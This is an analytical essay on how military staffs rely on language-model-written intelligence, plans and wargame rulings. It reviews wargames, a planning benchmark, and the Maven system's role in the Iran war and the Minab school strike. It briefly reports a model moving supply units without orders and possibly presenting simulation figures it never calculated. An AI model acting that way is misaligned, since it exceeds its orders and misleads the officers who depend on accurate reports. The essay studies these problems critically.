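*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examined how officials receive "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning intelligence derived wholly or partly from machine learning, including language models. The Alan Turing Institute carried out the study for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the government. Over seven months in 2023 and 2024, the researchers interviewed officials, held focus groups and ran a tabletop exercise in which senior officials responded to AI-enriched intelligence in a simulated scenario.

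Officials were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to work out their causes. They were more willing to trust an AI-enriched insight when it was supported by other intelligence from sources they could interpret without AI. They also wanted strong assurance of a system's performance and security before relying on it. Their technical knowledge varied greatly.

These instincts are reasonable, but model-written prose makes them hard to apply. An official may trust a system to spot trucks but distrust its explanation of what they are for. The depot paragraph uses the same assured tone for both. "Overhead imagery confirms military trucks" identifies the vehicles, while "a pattern typical of resupply" explains the night-time departures. The paragraph also seems corroborated because it mentions imagery, storage history and human sources. An official would need to see the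 original records to learn how weak each of these is.

Hughes and colleagues recommend standard wording for the limitations of AI-enriched intelligence, short expert briefings before the most important decisions, and formal accreditation of AI systems. They also recommend training decision-makers "to build their trust" in assessments that use AI. Their proposed basic briefings on how AI works could be valuable, but more trust is a poor goal for them, because a course could make officials accept every assessment more readily without helping them spot a bad one.

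They propose presenting the assessments themselves in layers, with a main text that is clear to people without technical knowledge and details about performance and limitations available on request. A busy minister would not have to read through all the error rates. However, this relies on readers asking for the details, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues on explanations, most participants never opened a source. The facts most likely to change a decision, such as the score of 0.54 and the age of the database entry, would be safer in the main text.

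## What military staffs report about plans and target assessments written by language models

Besides reading AI-enriched assessments, some staffs have had language models draft plans, decide the outcomes of mock battles and help build target lists. Officers and instructors have published accounts of this work, mostly of trials they ran themselves. The accounts rarely include a comparison group, and none gives the number of errors a staff accepted, so they show how a staff can go wrong with a model-written plan but not how often this happens.

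### Planning exercises at military colleges

The most direct report of overreliance comes from the US Army War College. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame set in the Pacific that officers on a course for theatre army staffs played on 18 July 2025. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution.

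Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed this about thirty minutes into play, and even then one member deferred to the system, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They blame automation bias and anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first proposal they see.

The episode doesn't isolate the effect of good writing, because the officer appealed to the machine's approval and might have deferred to a clumsily written plan too. A team can also anchor on a colleague's first draft. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". The team found the flaw within half an hour, when they saw in the game that the resources weren't there. With a real plan, a staff might not discover such a shortage until forces had begun to move.

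In a separate trial with theatre army staff officers in US Army Northern Command, the War College found that language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or retain material beyond their context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). Fluent prose can hide such faults, because a plan to move a brigade 400 kilometres overnight reads as well as a plan to move it 40.

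Officers don't always defer to a model's recommendations. On 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training worked out a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. But both they and the model left out Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought any such policy should address. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned Taiwan. One exercise with a 2024 model is far too little evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative AI is by design unable to raise considerations without precedent. A narrower and more useful lesson is that the students could tone down a recommendation they disliked, but nothing in the model's text prompted them to think of a subject it didn't mention.

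#### Wargames with a model as umpire

The US Army's Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, has used language models to decide the outcome of each turn of a wargame. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* describes a game on 12 November 2025 with 32 officers in two groups. They had spent three days developing courses of action for a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific. After each turn, the model wrote 800 to 1,200 words on the results, including tables of losses, supply levels and suggested questions for the commander.

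The officers completed nine turns in less than three hours, while groups without AI completed no more than two turns. On the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed. Senior observers judged the final plans comparable to those of experienced headquarters. An instructor and students who took part helped write the article, so they had an interest in the project's success, but the fuel shortage is a concrete example of a model helping a staff.

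The officers also had to correct the model repeatedly. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated missile salvos, adjusted loss estimates that were too optimistic, and stopped it from moving supply units without orders. Earlier versions of the set-up, which lacked the standard inputs and probability tables, had either lost track of the context or favoured the friendly side unacceptably. A planner might be tempted to accept the second kind of error because it makes their own work look good.

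The officers held a "validation huddle" of 60 to 90 seconds each turn. Reading the text alone would take three to five minutes at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. They may have read it before the huddle, since a turn lasted 15 to 25 minutes, but a huddle that short leaves time to question only a few points. No one can tell from their corrections how many errors they missed.

The numbers in these write-ups deserve caution too. According to the article, each turn involved hundreds of "monte carlo" iterations (repeated random trials), and the nine turns were equivalent to 900. The article lists probability tables among the system's components but no simulation program, so the model may have written figures that looked calculated, such as "25 percent mean losses, standard deviation 5," without running any trials.

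According to the same article, the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints, a series of exercises in human–machine teaming, cut the time needed to decide each outcome from hours to minutes. This gain in speed does not establish that the courses of action would have worked.

Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes another of the college's wargames, in which the staff let the model settle their doubt about its own ruling. A friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model's ruling left the friendly side with 75 percent of its combat power and the enemy with 40 percent. The staff thought this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning, and the model's explanation was that the ruling included the full effect of close air support, attack aviation and artillery. The staff then reran the turn. Friendly combat power fell to 70 percent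 with weak air support, 65 percent with weak artillery, and 55 percent with both weak.

The article treats this as proof that the first ruling was sound. The reruns show that the model's answers moved in a sensible direction, but a model that exaggerated the effect of all friendly firepower would have passed the same test. An umpire who ruled on the turn without seeing the model's answer would have provided a better check. The explanation may still have helped, because it reminded the staff of air support they had undervalued, which they could look up in the plan. But they had some reason to stay suspicious, since detailed prompts had consistently skewed results in favour of friendly forces earlier in the same wargame.

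#### Summaries that grew from three pages to 20

Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in which 61 students at the same college played the staff of an infantry division. A language model played the corps headquarters above them, sending them intelligence updates, damage reports and guidance. The one officer running this headquarters came from the medical service and was not an expert in targeting or intelligence collection.

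The intelligence and executive summaries rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but averaged 20 with the model. At roughly 500 words a page, three pages take about six minutes to read and 20 take about 42. The article presents the growth as greater depth, but also warns of "voluminous but shallow products" and of officers accepting them uncritically under time pressure. It does not report how much of the 20 pages the students read, or whether they made better decisions. As with the longer explanations in earlier experiments, the extra pages could make a staff feel better informed when it isn't.

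By the third day, the staff were feeding the model's earlier summaries back into it, and it began to project the enemy's movements five days ahead. In an exercise this does little harm, because the enemy is invented and only has to be consistent. In a real headquarters, a guess in one summary could become a source for later ones.

#### When students chose to use a model

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students access to a language model in four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. Using surveys and usage data, Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that students used it mostly in the early steps of planning, especially mission analysis, when a staff defines the problem. They used it less once they began to develop and compare courses of action, and they often asked one another instead of the model.

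Students turned to the model most readily outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when playing a supply or information planner than when planning artillery fire. Chapa and Cantu consider this reasonable because models are more useful to beginners than to experts. But officers then read the model's text mainly on subjects where they are least able to spot a mistake, and at the stage when a mistake can affect every later step.

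Chapa and Cantu recommend checkpoints at which teams must compare their work with the model's. The comparison could expose gaps if the team writes its own version first. If the model writes first, the team might become anchored on the model's plan, as happened at the War College.

### Coherent drafts that hid unresolved priorities

*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes a subtler problem than a mistake in a plan. Denzel wrote it as a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, where the planning team routinely used language models to draft and summarise. The team worked mostly on classified networks in the Maven Smart System, which gave them access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

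The planners were trying to define the purpose of the headquarters, which handles military readiness, relations with Japan, policy and diplomacy under different authorities and with different measures of success. The model produced a series of tidy accounts with the tasks sorted and the objectives grouped. All were defensible, but each failed in a different place, usually because it implicitly ranked one role above the others.

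Denzel argues that plans drafted by language models are dangerous because they are coherent. A campaign plan has to state which objective comes first when there aren't enough resources for all of them. A draft that gives five objectives equal space in well-ordered paragraphs looks finished even though nobody has made that choice. Denzel has seen staffs treat a model's coherent recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision. Before language models, a staff had to spend a long time writing such a plan, and was more likely to notice in the process that the objectives competed for resources.

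The Japan team caught the problem by generating several versions and looking for where each failed. They then advised the commander to accept three separate roles instead of combining them into one. This is an encouraging example of experts using fluent drafts well, though it comes from one planner's recollection, and the team had time to compare versions. It also shows a limit of the definition of overreliance, because a plan that avoids a hard choice may contain no false statement, and an experiment that counts accepted errors would then miss the problem.

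### What current models leave out of a plan

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) measures this kind of gap by testing 20 models on mission analysis. Each model received ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis, some of them incomplete or contradictory, and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements that planning experts had written across ten scenarios. Each requirement was a single point that a brief either met or didn't, and the grader ignored style and formatting.

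Requirements carry a weight of 2, 5 or 9, depending on importance, and specific wrong moves cost 5 or 9:

score = (weight of requirements met − weight of wrong moves made) / weight of all requirements

A brief that meets requirements worth 60 points out of 100 and makes one critical wrong move scores 0.51. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, averaged 0.57 and got 62 percent of the individual items right. Across the models, performance depended on how much a brief had to add to the documents.

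| What the requirement called for | Share that models met |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion from several documents | 49% |
| A judgment that no document states | 33% |

Models were weakest at identifying what information the commander still needs, which is where a commander needs most help in looking ahead. They met 31 percent of the requirements in this area, compared with 72 percent of those on the limits within which the force must operate.

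Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues classify about 60 percent of the failures to meet a requirement as outright omissions and under 2 percent as incorrect or unsupported content. They could not classify 28 percent. One packet, for example, named seven partner governments in a table. The brief cited that table three times but referred only to "willing regional partners", a phrase that reads well and isn't false but is too vague for a staff to plan from.

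The briefs also contained wrong moves, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact in the depot example. The grading model counted about four per brief, which may be too high. In a sample that four human planners also graded, the planners' majority found critical wrong moves in 9 percent of the cases, while the grading model flagged them in 45 percent. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the weak agreement on these items to confusion over their wording, and they corrected 13 of them before the main test.

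The benchmark also doesn't show that models plan worse than people. No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, and a human team might also miss many of the 1,257 points, particularly in 3,000 words. Three of the four researchers work at Scale AI, which makes Donovan and so has a commercial interest in military planning, though that gives it no obvious reason to make models look weak. The study didn't test whether planners notice the gaps when they read a brief without the list of requirements. That test would come much closer to measuring overreliance on model-written plans.

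### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

Planners at US Forces Japan used Palantir's Maven system for drafting. US forces also used it to help choose targets in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines many kinds of software, so a language model wrote only part of what its users saw.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage with computer vision. It now merges radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

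Maven has included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. Klare writes that commanders could use the two together to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Klare doesn't separate Claude's contribution from that of the rest of Maven. In March, The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role for Claude, reporting that it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, by contrast, reported that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

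These accounts may differ partly because they use "target" differently. If a model sorted existing database entries into a ranked list, one reporter might say it suggested targets and another that it pointed out places of interest. Denzel still provides the firmest evidence that Claude wrote prose for military readers in Maven, and that evidence concerns campaign planning in Japan. Klare describes lists and rankings in the Iran war, but neither Klare nor The New York Times describes a written justification for any particular target. It is therefore uncertain whether officers approving strikes read anything like the depot paragraph.

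Errors can also enter before a language model writes anything. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are for image recognition, and the software may have improved since.

Klare writes that human officers were supposed to review every target before a strike order. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplies target data, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplies imagery to update old entries, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, check what they receive. The newspaper also reports that officers sometimes don't verify information in the opening days of a war.

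Maven's language model has changed since the war began, or was due to change. Klare reported in May that the government had barred Anthropic from serving the military after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over its role. Klare doesn't say which model replaced Claude inside Maven or how far the switch had gone. Anyone who measured how Claude words its assessments would need to repeat the measurements on its successor.

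### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Earlier totals ranged from 165 to about 180. The public evidence about the strike is incomplete, though many commentators have cited it as an example of overreliance on AI.

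The Pentagon had not published the findings of its internal investigation as of 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The latest published findings from an official body come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. According to Crust News, the mission found in September "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and concluded that the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department did not consider the mission's report credible.

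Early reports attributed the strike to old data and human error. In March, The New York Times, citing people briefed on the US investigation's preliminary findings, reported that Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame, and officials thought this unlikely. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said the same. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI was involved, Central Command declined to comment.

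Later reports gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the unreleased review. The officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, so the headline is stronger than the findings. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

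Erfan and Crust News are openly partisan and relay Bloomberg's reporting second-hand, and the officials are unnamed. Still, O'Connor also mentions several media reports that cite overreliance on AI, so the March verdict of "human error" should not be treated as final. The two explanations are compatible, since people failed to correct an old entry and others may have relied on software to catch it.

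No public evidence shows that fluent or confident wording caused the strike. No published account quotes a model-written assessment of the school or shows that an officer found one persuasive. Bloomberg's sources describe a different error. If staff assumed the data were sound because there was no warning, they made what Kahn and colleagues call an error of omission, which could also have happened with a system that produces no text.

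According to Erfan, after the strike Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This could prevent some errors, but it could also give staff more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe. Its value therefore depends on how many bad entries it misses and whether staff know that number.

### How staffs differ from laboratory participants

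Trained staffs have several advantages over the crowd workers in most experiments. They know their subject, and the officers in the college wargames repeatedly used that knowledge to correct a model. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. Officers also have far more at stake than crowd workers paid a few cents per question, which should make many officers more careful.

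A staff also has several reviewers, whereas most experimental participants worked alone. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers look at different things. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 40 percent chance of noticing an error. If they work independently, all three miss it about 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If all three read the same summary that leaves out the record that would expose the error, the second and third reviewers add little, and the chance that all three miss it is close to 60 percent or higher.

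Reviewers may also assume that someone else has done the checking. The New York Times recalls that the US struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after the CIA wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. No language model was involved, so a long chain of review carries some of this risk even without machine-written text. A polished assessment could increase the risk because it looks as if someone else has already checked it.

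Staffs often have access to original imagery and reports, which most participants in experiments lacked. But most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened the sources they had, and at Minab the most useful note was reportedly in a system that the targeting staff did not see. Sources can help a reviewer only if the system links them to the assessment and the reviewer has time to open them.

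Military staffs may have much less time to check a model's output than participants in laboratory studies. Si and colleagues' participants needed 2.5 minutes to check one simple claim. O'Connor reports more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the war. One team reviewing the targets in sequence would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes. Staffs had probably prepared many of the targets in advance, so these figures understate the time available. But Erfan, citing Bloomberg, writes that Maven cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes.

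Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

Striking more targets leads to more wrong strikes even if reviewers remain as careful as before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Klare. If one in a hundred approvals were wrong, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would mean more than 130 wrong strikes. A staff could lower the error rate by using the time it saved to check each target more thoroughly. If it used that time to strike more targets instead, it would have to lower the error rate just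 to keep the number of mistakes from growing.

Late feedback may be the most lasting disadvantage. In several experiments, participants learned after each question whether they had been right. At Minab, the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit, but the Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting more than 120 days later. Central Command's chief had told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review.

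Minab drew worldwide attention. The people who approve a strike might never learn of a less visible mistake, such as hitting an empty warehouse, and could count it as a success. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine makes the decision.
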